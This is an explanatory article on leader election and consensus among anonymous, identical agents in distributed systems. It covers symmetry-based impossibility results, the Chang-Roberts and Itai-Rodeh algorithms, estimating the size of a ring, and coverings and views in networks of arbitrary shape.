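# Leader election and global agreement among anonymous agents

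## What identical agents are asked to do

A distributed system is a group of agents, such as computers, sensors, robots or programs, that carry out a common task by exchanging messages, often with nobody in charge. Two basic problems are leader election, in which the agents choose exactly one of themselves as leader, and consensus, in which they all agree on one value. Agents that have names can solve both with little trouble. Anonymous agents have no names, and they all run the same program from the same starting state, apart from any input value that each receives. To elect a leader, these agents must become different from one another, which consensus does not require.

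Suppose a wire joins two such machines. Both are deterministic, so a machine's current state and the messages it has just received determine everything it does next. They work in lockstep, each sending a message, receiving one and updating its memory in every round. Since they start in the same state, they send the same message in the first round, receive the same message and move to the same new state. They are therefore still identical when the second round starts, and the same is true of every later round. If the program ever makes one machine declare itself leader, it makes the other do so in the same round. No program, however long it runs, can give the pair exactly one leader. Gorain, Miller and Pelc (2020), in *Four Shades of Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Networks*, give this pair as the simplest network in which election is impossible, and even a full map of the network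 would not help the machines. The pair agrees automatically, however, because both machines always output the same value.

### The two problems

Leader election requires that exactly one agent be marked "leader" and every other agent "not leader". Some applications also require the other agents to know which one is the leader. If agents have names, the leader can send out its name. Without names, the others can identify the leader only by a route to it, written in port numbers. A port number is the number an agent privately assigns to one of its own links (link 0, link 1 and so on), and it contains no information about the agent at the other end.

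In consensus each agent starts with an input, its proposal, and must decide on a value once and for good. Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, sets three conditions, worded to allow for agents that fail:

- Agreement: no two non-faulty agents decide differently.
- Validity: if every agent starts with the same input, the non-faulty agents decide that input.
- Termination: every non-faulty agent decides sooner or later.

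Without validity the problem would be trivial, since a program that always outputs 0 satisfies agreement and termination. Many authors use a stricter form than Aspnes's, in which the decided value must be some agent's proposal. The two forms are equivalent when there are no faults and the only values are 0 and 1. With more values, they can differ. If one agent proposes 1 and another proposes 2, Aspnes's form lets them decide on 3. Agreement and validity are safety properties (the agents never decide anything wrong), while termination is a liveness property (they eventually decide something). Agents that never decide satisfy the safety properties but not liveness.

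### What anonymity takes away

Anonymity removes identifiers, differences between programs and differences between starting states, any one of which would make election trivial. Bakhshi, Fokkink and colleagues point out in *Leader Election in Anonymous Rings* that if programs could differ, one process could output "leader" and the rest "not leader". A single bit, set to 1 in one agent's memory and 0 in everyone else's, would also be enough. These differences are nearly equivalent, because a name is only a number in an agent's starting memory, and agents running the same program can behave differently if each first looks up its own number. In every such case, somebody outside the system has already done the symmetry breaking, which means bringing identical agents into different states.

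The definition allows the agents to differ only in their inputs, which is not enough to guarantee that they can elect a leader. Suppose the two machines on the wire hold the inputs 3 and 7. After one exchange, each has seen both numbers, and they reach consensus by both deciding on the larger, 7. The machine whose input was 7 could also declare itself leader. If both inputs are 7, the consensus rule still works, since both machines decide 7, but the election rule fails because the machines are back in the symmetric case. An election algorithm has to work for every combination of inputs, so it cannot rely on the inputs being different.

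Anonymous agents can also lose the ability to count how many others sent the same value. *Fault-Tolerant Consensus in Unknown and Anonymous Networks* (2009) models nameless processes that broadcast to a group of unknown size. Each process receives a round's messages as a set, with no separate entry for each sender. Three reports of the value 7 therefore look the same as one, and a process cannot tell which value has the majority.

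### From a leader to a common value, and back

A leader can produce agreement by sending its input to its neighbours. Each agent passes the message on over all its links the first time it arrives, and every agent decides the value in it. The agents don't need names or need to know where the leader is. The decided value is the leader's input, so validity holds in either form. This assumes that nothing fails. If the leader crashes before it sends anything, the other agents wait forever.

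Conversely, agents can use a consensus algorithm to elect a leader if they have names. Each agent proposes its own name, the stricter form of validity ensures that the chosen name belongs to one of them, and that agent becomes the leader. The two problems are therefore nearly equivalent when agents have names and there are no faults. Agents without names can still agree on a value, such as 7 or blue, but that value doesn't identify a leader.

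Agents can reach agreement without names. Suppose that *n* agents form a connected network, know *n*, and work in synchronized rounds. In each round, every agent sends its neighbours the largest input it has seen so far. The agents don't need to know who sent each value. No two agents are more than *n* − 1 links apart, so after *n* − 1 rounds every agent has seen the largest input and decides on it.

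Kranakis (1996), in *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks*, reports a sharper result by Attiya, Snir and Warmuth for identical processors on a ring that know its size and share a sense of direction. If each processor holds a 0 or a 1, they can compute exactly those functions whose value stays the same when all the inputs shift one place round the ring. They can therefore determine whether any input is a 1 or which value has the majority, but not which value is at position one. They also cannot elect a leader, because that would require singling out a position. Agreement does not require common rounds. Guerraoui and Ruppert (2005), in *What Can Be Implemented Anonymously?*, list consensus among the things that anonymous processes can do through shared memory cells while running at their own varying speeds, as long as none of them fails.

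### Election by the largest name

Leader election began as a way to replace a lost token in a token ring, an early design for local networks. The machines are arranged in a circle and pass round a special message called the token, and only the machine holding it may transmit. If the token is lost, no machine may transmit until a new one is issued. Exactly one machine must issue it, because transmissions can collide if there are two tokens. LeLann described the problem in 1977. *An Improved Algorithm for Decentralized Extrema-Finding in Circular Configurations of Processes* (Chang and Roberts, 1979) summarises LeLann's solution, in which each machine sends its own number all the way round the ring, collects the other machines' numbers, sorts the list, and becomes leader if its own number is the highest.

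Chang and Roberts then eliminated most of the messages with one rule. Each machine passes on any number larger than its own and discards any smaller one. A machine that receives a number equal to its own is the leader. Every other machine must pass a number on before it can return to its sender, so only the largest number makes it all the way around.

Suppose machines 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3 form a ring in that order, each sending to the next and machine 3 sending to machine 2. Numbers 2 and 1 each go one step, stopping at machines 5 and 4 respectively. Number 4 passes machines 3 and 2 and stops at machine 5 after three steps. Number 3 also stops at machine 5, after two steps. Number 5 goes all five steps, and machine 5 becomes leader. That makes 12 messages, compared with 25 if every number makes the full circle. The average over all possible orderings is *n*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), or about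 519 messages for a ring of 100 machines, where full circles would take 10,000. The machines don't need to know *n*.

The idea also works in networks of any shape, where agents spread the largest name they have seen and drop the rest. However, it requires distinct names. If all five machines in the ring have the number 5, each receives a 5 from its neighbour and treats it as its own number returning, so after one step the ring has five leaders.

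### Knowing that it is over

An agent knows something when its memory could not be in its current state if that thing were false. The winner of a Chang-Roberts election knows that it has won. Aspnes notes that when the winner gets its number back, every other machine already holds that number but cannot rule out that a larger one is still on its way.

An algorithm terminates when every agent knows that it has finished. It stabilises when the outputs stop changing, whether or not the agents know it. Here the winner can turn stabilisation into termination by making a final announcement, which takes *n* more messages and doubles the running time. This is not always possible. Bakhshi and colleagues describe a scheme by Israeli and Jalfon for anonymous rings, in which several tokens wander at random and merge when they meet, until one remains. Agents that do not know the size of the ring can never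 be sure that only one token is left.

### Timing, size, shape and chance

Whether anonymous agents can solve a given problem depends heavily on the exact assumptions. Kranakis lists eight common ones, each of which an author may adopt or negate, so these alone give 256 combinations.

Timing is one of them. Synchronous agents act in common rounds, like the two machines on the wire. Asynchronous agents face message delays with no known limit. An election algorithm can't rely on one machine's message arriving first, because it has to work under every pattern of delays, including perfect lockstep. The deterministic pair therefore fails here as well. Angluin proved in 1980 that deterministic election is also impossible on larger rings of identical agents.

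Knowing the number of agents, *n*, lets an agent determine when it has heard from everyone. Without *n*, agents that pass on the largest input do not know when to stop. Kranakis reports that identical processors on a ring can compute only constant functions of their inputs if they do not know the ring's size, and a constant output violates validity. Agreement therefore has its own conditions, but they are weaker than those for election, which deterministic agents on a ring cannot achieve even when they know *n*.

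The shape of a network can distinguish agents that have no names. In a row of three agents, the middle one has two links and the others have one each, so the program "lead if you have two links" elects a leader. On a ring, every agent has two links, so this program doesn't single one out. An agent that crashes or sends false information can also make agreement difficult.

The last resource is chance. Suppose each of the two machines has a coin. In every round, both flip and send each other the result. If the results differ, the machine with heads becomes the leader; if they match, the machines flip again. Each round settles the election with probability 1/2, so the election takes two rounds on average, and the chance that it is still undecided after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Computer scientists call an algorithm that is never wrong but has a random running time a Las Vegas algorithm.

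A Monte Carlo algorithm always stops but may be wrong. For instance, agents on a ring can each draw a long random number and use it as a name in a Chang-Roberts election. Aspnes mentions this variant, which needs no initial names but has a small probability of electing two leaders. With 1,000 agents and 64-bit numbers, the chance that any two numbers coincide is below three in a hundred trillion. The agents need some idea of *n* to choose numbers that are long enough.

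No algorithm for the two machines can be error-free and always finish by a fixed deadline. Suppose a randomised election always succeeded within 100 rounds. It would have to succeed even in the unlikely case that the two machines' coins matched on every toss, but then the machines would stay identical throughout.

### Why study agents without names

Most work on distributed computing assumes that each computer has a name, and most real computers do. Privacy is one reason to drop the assumption. Guerraoui and Ruppert (2007), in *Anonymous and fault-tolerant shared-memory computing*, consider processes that have identifiers but withhold them. Cost is another reason. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues imagine a flock of birds carrying very simple sensors, each with a small, fixed number of bits of memory, and ask whether the sensors can detect that at least five birds have a raised temperature.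 Molecules in a solution have no names, and researchers study chemical reactions with the same kind of model.

Bakhshi and colleagues observe that a growing network may accidentally give two processes the same identity, an error that cannot affect an algorithm that doesn't use identities. They add that some systems, including the FireWire standard for connecting devices, avoid sending identities for efficiency.

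There is also a theoretical reason to remove names, which is to find out what they are needed for. Angluin's 1980 paper started from that question. In the passage that Kranakis quotes, she asked how much a processor must know about its own identity, the other processors and the connections between them before the network can do anything useful.

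## A ring of identical processors

The *n* processors form a ring in which each sends messages to the next one clockwise, so no position differs from any other. Angluin's question about how much processors need to know has its clearest answers on the ring. Those answers depend mainly on whether the processors can use random numbers and on how precisely they know *n*.

### Why deterministic processors never elect a leader

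The argument for two machines on a wire extends to a ring of any size by induction on the number of rounds. The processors start in the same state. If they are all in the same state after *k* rounds, they all send the same message in round *k* + 1, so each receives that message and moves to the same new state. The processors are therefore identical after every round.

If any processor ever enters the state "leader", all *n* enter it in the same round. The lecture notes *Leader Election* point out that this is true even if the processors know *n*, because *n* is then just a constant in the program they share. It is also true if they agree on which way is clockwise.

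### Angluin's four processors

Angluin's own 1980 proof uses a ring of four, because processors in that model have an extra way of becoming different. *On the power of synchronization between two adjacent processes* (Chalopin and Métivier, 2010) describes the model. At each step, two neighbours exchange messages and change state together while all the others stay as they are, so there are no common rounds. A coin toss may decide which neighbour plays which part in the exchange, so identical neighbours can end up in different states. Two processors joined by a wire can therefore elect a leader in one step.

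The four processors are numbered 1 to 4 around the ring, though they cannot see the numbers. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, summarise Angluin's argument that opposite processors can stay in the same state. Suppose processors 1 and 2 exchange messages, leaving 1 in state X and 2 in state Y. Processors 3 and 4 may then do the same, leaving 3 in X and 4 in Y. If 2 and 3 exchange messages next, 4 and 1 may follow with the same outcome. After each such pair of exchanges, 1 is in the same state as 3, and 2 is in the same state as 4. If 1 becomes leader, so does 3. An election algorithm must work for every order of exchanges and every result of the tosses, including these.

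On a ring of six, processors 1, 3 and 5 can stay alike in the same way, and so can 2, 4 and 6. Boldi, Shammah and colleagues, in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, note that Angluin's general result, which rests on coverings (maps onto a smaller network that looks the same from every processor), rules out election on every ring of composite length. On a ring of prime length, a pattern of states can repeat only if every processor is in the same state, and one exchange that leaves two processors in different states destroys that pattern. Chalopin and Métivier confirm that processors on a prime ring can elect a leader in Angluin's model if they know *n*. Processors running in lockstep still cannot. In Angluin's model, part of the symmetry breaking comes from outside the program, which does not pick the pair that acts next.

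### Election with pebbles

Itai and Rodeh, who first presented their work in 1981, gave every processor its own source of random numbers. Their simplest algorithm is for synchronous processors that know *n*. It runs in phases of *n* time slots, and a message takes one slot to reach the next processor. Let *a* be the number of processors still competing, which Itai and Rodeh call active. At the start all of them are, so *a* = *n*. Each phase has three steps:

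1. Every active processor becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*.
2. Every candidate sends off a pebble, which is a one-bit message with no name on it.
3. For *n* slots, all processors pass on the pebbles that reach them and count them, with each candidate including its own. At the end every pebble is back at its sender, and every processor has the same count, *c*, which is the number of candidates.

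What happens next depends on the count:

- If *c* = 0, the phase was useless, and the same active processors try again.
- If *c* = 1, the only candidate becomes the leader, and all the others know that they are not.
- If *c* > 1, the candidates stay active and everyone else drops out, though still passing on pebbles. The new value of *a* is *c*.

Each processor can tell from the clock when its own pebble should return, because every pebble is due back at its sender after exactly *n* slots. The processor therefore does not have to recognise its pebble, which would be impossible without names.

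The number of candidates follows the binomial distribution. The probability that *c* out of *a* active processors become candidates is

*p*(*a*, *c*) = C(*a*, *c*) × (1/*a*)^*c* × (1 − 1/*a*)^(*a* − *c*),

where C(*a*, *c*) is the number of ways to pick *c* processors out of *a*. Let *l*(*a*) be the expected number of phases needed to get from *a* active processors to a leader, with *l*(1) = 0. One phase always takes place, and what remains after it depends on the count, so

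*l*(*a*) = 1 + *p*(*a*, 0) *l*(*a*) + *p*(*a*, 1) *l*(1) + *p*(*a*, 2) *l*(2) + … + *p*(*a*, *a*) *l*(*a*).

The unknown *l*(*a*) appears on the right twice, because the ring makes no progress if nobody becomes a candidate or if everybody does. Solving for it gives

*l*(*a*) = [1 + *p*(*a*, 2) *l*(2) + … + *p*(*a*, *a* − 1) *l*(*a* − 1)] / [1 − *p*(*a*, 0) − *p*(*a*, *a*)].

For two processors the sum in the numerator is empty, so *l*(2) = 1/(1 − 1/4 − 1/4) = 2, the same average as for the two machines with coins. For three, *l*(3) = (1 + 6/27 × 2)/(1 − 8/27 − 1/27) = 13/6, or about 2.17. For four, *l*(4) = (1 + 54/256 × 2 + 12/256 × 13/6)/(1 − 81/256 − 1/256) = 65/29, or about 2.24.

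Itai and Rodeh prove that *l*(*a*) converges to about 2.4417 as *a* grows. A cruder bound follows from the probability of exactly one candidate, (1 − 1/*a*)^(*a* − 1), which is above 1/e, or about 0.37, for every *a*. Each phase therefore has at least that chance of being the last, so the average number of phases stays below e, or about 2.72.

Here is one possible run on a ring of four processors, A, B, C and D. In slots 0 to 3, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/4. In this run none does, which has probability 81/256, or 32%. No pebbles move, and everyone's count is 0. In slot 4 they try again, and A and C become candidates. A's pebble reaches B in slot 5, C in slot 6, D in slot 7 and A again in slot 8, while C's pebble travels half a circle ahead of it. All four processors count two pebbles, so B and D drop out. A and C are now opposite each other and in matching states, the position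 from which Angluin's processors could not escape. In slot 8 each becomes a candidate with probability 1/2, and this time A does and C does not. One pebble goes round, everyone counts 1, and A becomes leader at slot 12. The run took three phases and three pebbles, each of which crossed four links, so it used 12 bits.

A and C could keep making matching choices forever, but the probability of this is zero. The algorithm never elects two leaders, so it is a Las Vegas algorithm. When *a* processors each send a pebble with probability 1/*a*, a phase has one pebble and uses *n* bits on average. An election takes, on average, at most about 2.442*n* bits and the same number of time slots. For a ring of 100 processors, that is about 244 one-bit messages, compared with an average of 519 messages, each containing a name, in a Chang-Roberts election. This reduction depends on common time slots and on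 knowing *n*, neither of which the Chang-Roberts algorithm needs.

### Comparing patterns, and doing without a clock

A second algorithm, which follows a suggestion by Lempel, uses the timing of the pebbles as well as their number. All processors stay active, and each sends a pebble with probability *q*/*n*, where *q* is a constant in the program. Each processor records a 1 for every slot in which a pebble passes and a 0 for every other slot. The resulting words are rotations of one another, so each processor can work out all the others' words. If all *n* words are different, the processor with the smallest one becomes leader. Otherwise, all processors start again.

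If the two pebbles on a ring of four come from neighbours, the words are 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1001. They all differ, so the processor with 0011 wins at once, whereas the counting algorithm would need at least one more phase. If the pebbles come from opposite processors, two processors have the word 1010 and two have 0101, so the phase fails.

On a large ring, repeating patterns are so rare that a phase almost always fails because no processor sends a pebble, which has a probability of about e^(−*q*). The expected number of phases therefore approaches 1/(1 − e^(−*q*)), or about 1.58 for *q* = 1. Each processor sends an average of *q* times that many bits, which is also about 1.58 for *q* = 1. Lowering *q* reduces the number of bits but takes longer. With *q* = 0.1, an election takes only 1.05 bits per processor but 10.5 phases. The algorithm also needs up to *n* bits of memory per processor,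 whereas the counting algorithm stores only a number no larger than *n*.

Asynchronous processors cannot count slots, so Itai and Rodeh have them reduce the number of active processors by tossing coins. In each round, every active processor picks 0 or 1 and sends its choice to the next active processor. It drops out if it picked 0 and the active processor before it picked 1. This happens with probability 1/4, so about a quarter of the active processors leave each round. They can never all leave, because a processor drops out only if another picked 1, and any processor that picked 1 stays active.

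After about 5 log₂ *n* rounds, each survivor sends a counter around the ring. The counter goes up by one at every processor, so it equals *n* when it returns to its sender, and it reveals any other survivor it passes. If more than one survivor remains, they start again. For 1,000 processors, the chance of this after about 50 rounds is below 1 in 3,000. Each round uses *n* bits, and the average total is of order *n* log *n*.

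Fokkink and Pang (2006), in *Variations on Itai-Rodeh Leader Election for Anonymous Rings*, describe an asynchronous version that adapts the Chang-Roberts election and uses on the order of *n* log *n* messages on average. Each processor draws a random name from a fixed range and sends it around the ring with a hop counter. The message also carries a marker that changes from clean to dirty when it passes another processor with the same name. A processor becomes leader if its own message returns clean. If the message returns dirty, the processor draws a new name for another round. Processors that receive a larger name than their own drop out.

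Each message also needs a round number if messages can overtake one another. Suppose two of three processors draw 9 and the third draws 5. The third drops out, but its message is slow. The other two discover the tie and draw again, getting 2 and 3. If the old 5 then reaches them, they both drop out, and no leader is left. Round numbers let them recognise and discard the old message. Fokkink and Pang proved that round numbers are unnecessary if each link delivers messages in order, and they checked the simpler algorithm by computer on rings of up to four processors. *Asynchronous Bounded Expected Delay Networks* (2010) reduces the average number of messages to order *n* for rings in which the average message delay is bounded.

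### When the size of the ring is unknown

All these algorithms use *n*. Without it, even processors that can toss coins cannot elect a leader and be certain of the result. Suppose that three processors on a ring, each tossing one coin per round, elect a leader in five rounds in one run. Now suppose that six processors run the same program on a larger ring. The last three make the same tosses as the first three with probability 1 in 32,768. If the first three also repeat the tosses of the successful run, every processor receives the same messages as its counterpart on the ring of three, and after five rounds two opposite processors declare themselves leader.

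An algorithm that is never wrong can exclude this outcome only by never finishing on the ring of three. *Dining Philosophers, Leader Election and Ring Size problems, in the quantum setting* (2017) gives the strongest form of this result: if *n* is unknown, a randomised algorithm for non-quantum processors that always avoids a second leader cannot terminate in any execution, on a ring of any size.

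If a small risk of error is accepted instead, the risk does not stay small on a large ring, because the same accident has many chances to happen. In the earlier five-round run on three processors, a message can cross at most five links, so a processor's state depends only on its own tosses and those of the five processors behind it, at most 30 tosses in all. Suppose the small ring is unrolled into a line that keeps repeating its three processors. Any six neighbours on a very large ring have a probability of at least 1 in 2^30, or about 1 in a billion, of making the same tosses as six given successive processors on the line. When they do, the last of the six behaves exactly like its counterpart on the ring of three, so it becomes leader if that counterpart did.

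A ring of 60 billion processors contains 10 billion separate groups of six. On average more than nine of these groups match, and each supplies a leader. The chance that none matches is below 1 in 10,000.

Itai and Rodeh prove that no terminating algorithm for finding the size of an asynchronous ring can guarantee any fixed chance of success, even 1%, on rings of every size. Suppose a stretch of a large ring imitates a small ring with some probability *s* > 0. Then *m* separate stretches all fail to do so with probability (1 − *s*)^*m*, which goes to zero as the ring grows, so some processor almost certainly stops with the wrong size. *Content-Oblivious Leader Election on Rings* (2024) extends the result to leader election, since a leader could easily count the processors.

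The same effect occurs with random names of a fixed length. On a ring of 2^70 processors with 64-bit names, about 64 processors would draw the largest possible name, and each would mistake the message from the next of these processors for its own.

### A rough idea of the size

Processors need only know some number *N* with *N* ≤ *n* < 2*N*, not the exact value of *n*, because no ring in that range is twice as large as another. In Itai and Rodeh's algorithm for this case, each processor first becomes a candidate with a small probability. If none does, they repeat the draw. The candidates then have to find out whether there is more than one.

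If *N* = 4, the ring has between four and seven processors. Each candidate sends a bit and stops any bit that reaches it, and every processor waits *N* − 1 = 3 slots. A lone candidate receives nothing in that time, because its bit needs at least four slots to travel around the ring. If there are several candidates, the gaps between them add up to at most seven links, so at least one gap is three links or shorter. The candidate at the far end of that gap receives a bit, which shows that there is another candidate. It then sends an alarm, which reaches every processor within the next 2*N* − 1 = 7 slots, and the election starts again. If no alarm arrives in those seven slots, the lone candidate is the leader.

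On a ring of eight, two opposite candidates would be four links apart, so neither would receive anything in three slots and both would become leader. *Asynchronous Bounded Expected Delay Networks* reports that this problem is general, since no randomised algorithm can elect a leader if the processors know the size only to within a factor of two.

Once there is a leader, every processor can learn *n*. The leader sends a bit twice around the ring, and each processor counts the time slots between the bit's first and second passes. Electing the leader takes at most about 10*n* + *N* bits and 35*N* time slots on average.

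### Falling silent without knowing the answer is right

Processors with no estimate of *n* can still compute it with high probability, but they can never detect that they have the right value. Itai and Rodeh use the term message termination for a state in which no messages are in transit and no processor will send another unless it receives one. Message termination is a form of stabilisation, because an observer watching every link could see that the computation was over but the processors cannot.

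In their algorithm, each processor keeps an estimate *k*, initially 2, of the ring's size *n*. It picks a random bit and sends a message with the estimate and the bit to the processor *k* links ahead, which is the sender itself if *k* = *n* and another processor otherwise. The receiver compares the message with its own estimate and bit. If both agree, it treats the message as its own and counts the test as passed. If the estimates agree but the bits differ, the message must have come from another processor, so the ring has more than *k* processors. The receiver then raises its estimate to *k* + 1 and restarts its tests. Processors also adopt any larger estimate that reaches them. After passing *r* tests with the same estimate, a processor stops sending messages of its own.

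Suppose that every processor on a ring of six estimates the ring's size as 3. Each message ends at the opposite processor, and the mistake survives a test only if the two processors in each of the three opposite pairs have picked the same bit, which has probability 1/8. With *r* = 10, the mistake survives every test with probability (1/8)^10, or about 1 in a billion. For a ring of any size, Itai and Rodeh bound the probability of a wrong final answer by 2^(−*nr*/2), so the guarantee improves as the ring grows. The number of messages can grow in proportion to *rn*³.

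The unrolling argument does not rule this out. On a very large ring, some stretch will temporarily settle on an estimate that is too small, but a larger estimate from elsewhere eventually reaches it and corrects the error. But a processor that has terminated no longer accepts corrections. A leader can be elected in the same tentative way, as the algorithm in *Content-Oblivious Leader Election on Rings* does even with messages that have no content.

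### What the ring can agree on

Deterministic processors that cannot elect a leader can still agree on facts about their inputs. If the ring has a known size and a shared direction, they can compute exactly the functions whose values stay the same when the inputs are rotated around the ring. Kranakis reports this result, which Attiya, Snir and Warmuth proved in *Computing on an Anonymous Ring*.

Such functions are computable because every processor can send its input to the next and then pass on whatever arrives, until it has seen all *n* inputs. With inputs 1, 0, 1 and 1 on a ring of four, the processors end up with the lists 1011, 0111, 1110 and 1101, each beginning with its owner's input. The processors cannot tell which list is in the original order, but a function unaffected by rotation has the same value for all four. Conversely, every computable function must be unaffected by rotation,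 because rotating the inputs only moves each computation to another processor, and all processors must output the same value. If the processors do not agree on which way is clockwise, reversing the order of the inputs must also leave the value unchanged.

Agreement also needs some knowledge of *n*, by an argument like the unrolling one. Suppose an algorithm makes the processors decide 0 within *T* rounds on some ring where every input is 0, and 1 within *T* rounds on some ring where every input is 1. In a large ring with a long stretch of 0s and a long stretch of 1s, nothing from outside either stretch can reach its middle in *T* rounds, so a processor in the middle of the 0s decides 0 and one in the middle of the 1s decides 1. Knowing any upper bound on *n*, however loose, prevents this failure, because synchronous processors can pass on the largest input for that many rounds. A loose bound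 is not enough for an election that is never wrong, even if the processors can flip coins.

Attiya and colleagues show that no single algorithm can compute the sum of the inputs on two rings of different sizes. If every input is 1, the processors on both rings receive the same messages at every step and must give the same answer, even though the sums differ.

If the processors can each tell their two neighbours apart but share no notion of left and right, no deterministic program can guarantee that they agree on a direction when *n* is even, even if they know *n*. If *n* is odd, they can adopt the direction that most of them already use. If *n* is even, half of the ring may face one way and half the other, so that each processor has a mirror image with the same surroundings and the opposite orientation. A deterministic program makes both processors in such a pair reverse direction or neither,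 so they still disagree. The processors have no shared way to write down a direction, and choosing one requires breaking the symmetry between the two halves.

Where agreement is possible, anonymity can make it require many messages. The OR function, for example, is 1 if at least one input is 1. On an asynchronous ring where all inputs are 0, messages may arrive in lockstep, which keeps all processors identical, so whenever one sends a message, all *n* do. They must continue for about *n*/2 rounds, because before then a processor could not have heard about a single 1 on the opposite side. Every round must include messages, since asynchronous processors act only when a message arrives. The total is therefore at least about *n*²/2 messages. Attiya and colleagues raise the bound to *n*(*n* − 1) for the AND function, and swapping 0 and 1 gives the same bound for OR. That number of messages is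 also sufficient, and for a ring of 100 it is 9,900.

Processors that share a common clock need far fewer messages. Those with input 1 send a message in both directions, and those with input 0 pass it on. If a processor with input 0 has received nothing after *n*/2 rounds, it can conclude that every input is 0. The number of messages grows in proportion to *n*, and the processors send none if every input is 0.

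A leader would also help, because it could collect the inputs in one trip around the ring and announce the result in another, using 200 messages for a ring of 100. Asynchronous processors with coins can therefore save messages on average by first electing a leader, which takes order *n* log *n* bits, and then computing OR. *Better Computing on the Anonymous Ring* (1991) lowers the average further. With one random bit per processor and a small fixed probability of error, asynchronous processors can compute any computable function with a number of messages proportional to *n*.

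## A fixed network of any shape

In an irregular network, processors that start out identical may have different surroundings, which they can use to elect a leader. Deterministic processors can do this exactly when the network, including its port numbers, does not look to them like several copies of a smaller structure. The processors considered here, also called nodes, exchange messages over two-way links, never fail, and know the number of nodes *n* unless stated otherwise.

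### Coverings

Port numbers alone can distinguish one node of a ring from the others. Suppose that nodes A, B and C form a ring in clockwise order. At B and C, link 0 leads clockwise and link 1 anticlockwise, while at A the numbers are reversed. Every message includes the sender's number for the link. After one exchange, A finds that each of its links has the same number at both ends, whereas B and C each have only one such link. The program "lead if both your links have matching numbers" therefore elects A.

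Suppose a ring has six nodes, 1 to 6, and the port numbers are reversed at 1 and 4 only. We can map 1 and 4 to A, 2 and 5 to B, and 3 and 6 to C. Node 2 has links to 1 and 3, just as B has links to A and C, with the same port numbers at both ends of each link. The other five nodes match their images in the same way. This map is an example of a covering, which maps a larger network onto a smaller one so that each node's links correspond one to one with the links of its image, port numbers included. On the ring of six, the program elects both 1 and 4.

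Angluin's lifting lemma shows that no deterministic program avoids this problem. When any such program runs on the small ring, the large ring can run so that each pair of copies does whatever its image does. If B receives a message from A, then 2 receives the same message from 1, and 5 receives it from 4, through the same port as B. If nodes 2 and 5 were in B's state beforehand, they move to B's new state and send the same replies. All nodes start in the same state, so by induction every node on the large ring is always in the state of its image. An asynchronous network can produce the message delays this requires, and in lockstep they happen automatically.

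Every node of the smaller network has the same number of copies, *q*, in the larger one. If a route leads from A to B on the small ring, the same port numbers lead from each copy of A on the large ring to a different copy of B, because retracing the route from any copy of B leads back to only one copy of A. If one copy of a node becomes leader, all *q* copies do. The number of leaders is therefore a multiple of *q*, so a network with *q* of 2 or more cannot elect exactly one leader, even if every node has a full map.

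The smaller network may need a link from a node to itself. *Revisiting the Role of Coverings in Anonymous Networks* (Casteigts, Métivier and Robson, 2021) gives the example of two linked nodes, which cannot elect a leader. They cover a single node whose only link leads back to itself, so that it receives every message it sends. The only smaller network without such a link is a single node with no links, which the two nodes do not cover. Similarly, a ring of any length whose ports all follow one direction covers a single node.

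### What a node can learn

Nodes can discover whether they have copies by exchanging descriptions of their surroundings. A node's view is a tree with the node at the root and a branch for each link to a neighbour, labelled with the port numbers at both ends. Each branch leads to that neighbour's view, so the tree is infinite and includes routes that double back. It contains everything the node could learn from its neighbours, apart from any inputs, which the nodes can add as labels. Two nodes have the same view exactly when some covering maps them to the same node.

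Deterministic nodes only need to compare views to a limited depth. Kranakis reports that Yamashita and Kameda first proved that a depth of *n*² is enough, and that Norris reduced it to *n* − 1 in 1995. The smaller bound follows from grouping nodes that have the same view. At depth 0 all nodes have the same view, so there is one group. Each further level can split groups but never merge them. If a level causes no split, no later level does, because a node's view at each depth depends only on its port numbers and its neighbours' views at the previous depth. There can be at most *n* groups, so all the splits happen within the first *n* − 1 levels.

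In some networks the nodes have to look much further than the network's diameter *D*, the largest distance between two nodes. *Distinguishing views in symmetric networks* (2015) proves that, for every number of nodes *n* and diameter *D*, there are networks with pairs of nodes whose views agree to a depth of order *D* log(*n*/*D*) and then differ.

A view written out in full soon becomes too large to send. In a network with three links per node, a view of depth 20 has about 3.5 billion endpoints. But many of its subtrees are identical, and Casteigts and colleagues cite a method by Tani that stores the repeated parts compactly, so message size grows only as a power of *n*.

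### The condition for election

Every node has the same number of copies, so every view occurs equally often. In *Computing on anonymous networks. II. Decision and membership problems*, Yamashita and Kameda (1996) center their analysis on symmetricity, which for a given port numbering is the number of nodes that share each view. The symmetricity of the network is the largest such value over all port numberings. If the nodes know *n*, they can elect a leader under every port numbering exactly when the network's symmetricity is 1.

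The lifting lemma proves that a higher value makes election impossible. For the other direction, an election algorithm can use the views directly:

1. For 2*n* − 2 rounds, every node sends its current view to all its neighbours and combines the views it receives into one that is a level deeper. Asynchronous nodes can keep to these rounds by waiting for a message from every neighbour before starting the next.
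2. Each node lists the different views of depth *n* − 1 inside its own tree. The tree is deep enough to contain such a view for every node in the network, since no node is more than *n* − 1 links away.
3. If the list has *n* entries, no two nodes share a view, and the node whose view comes first in a fixed order becomes leader. If the list is shorter, all nodes report that election is impossible.

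Boldi and colleagues require an algorithm to elect a leader whenever the network's actual port numbering allows it, as this one does. Yamashita and Kameda let the algorithm give up even then, if some other numbering of the same network would make election impossible.

The algorithm needs the exact value of *n*, because nodes can work out the smallest network that theirs covers but not how many copies of it there are. On the rings of three and six with reversed ports, every node finds three different views. The nodes can conclude that A is unique only if they know that *n* = 3.

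Mazurkiewicz's algorithm does not use views and can take advantage of uneven message delays. Each node picks a tentative number and changes it if it learns of another node with the same number and a stronger claim under a fixed rule. If one of two linked nodes wakes first, it takes the number 1 and sends it to the other. If the message arrives before the second node has started, that node takes 2, and the pair has a leader. If both wake together, both take 1, and neither changes because neither has the stronger claim. The algorithm is therefore certain to succeed only on networks where the views all differ, but it sometimes succeeds on others.

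### Some small networks

In a path of three nodes, only the middle one has two links, so its view is unique. All views in a network occur equally often, so the views of the two ends must also be unique. They differ because the middle node labels its link to one end 0 and its link to the other 1. In a network of just two linked nodes, both have the same view, an endless chain of single links, so the symmetricity is 2.

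A ring of four nodes has symmetricity 4 because all the nodes have the same view when port 0 leads clockwise at every node. Other numberings can reduce the symmetry. Swapping the port numbers at one node gives all four nodes different views, so they can elect a leader. Swapping them at two neighbouring nodes gives two views, each shared by two nodes.

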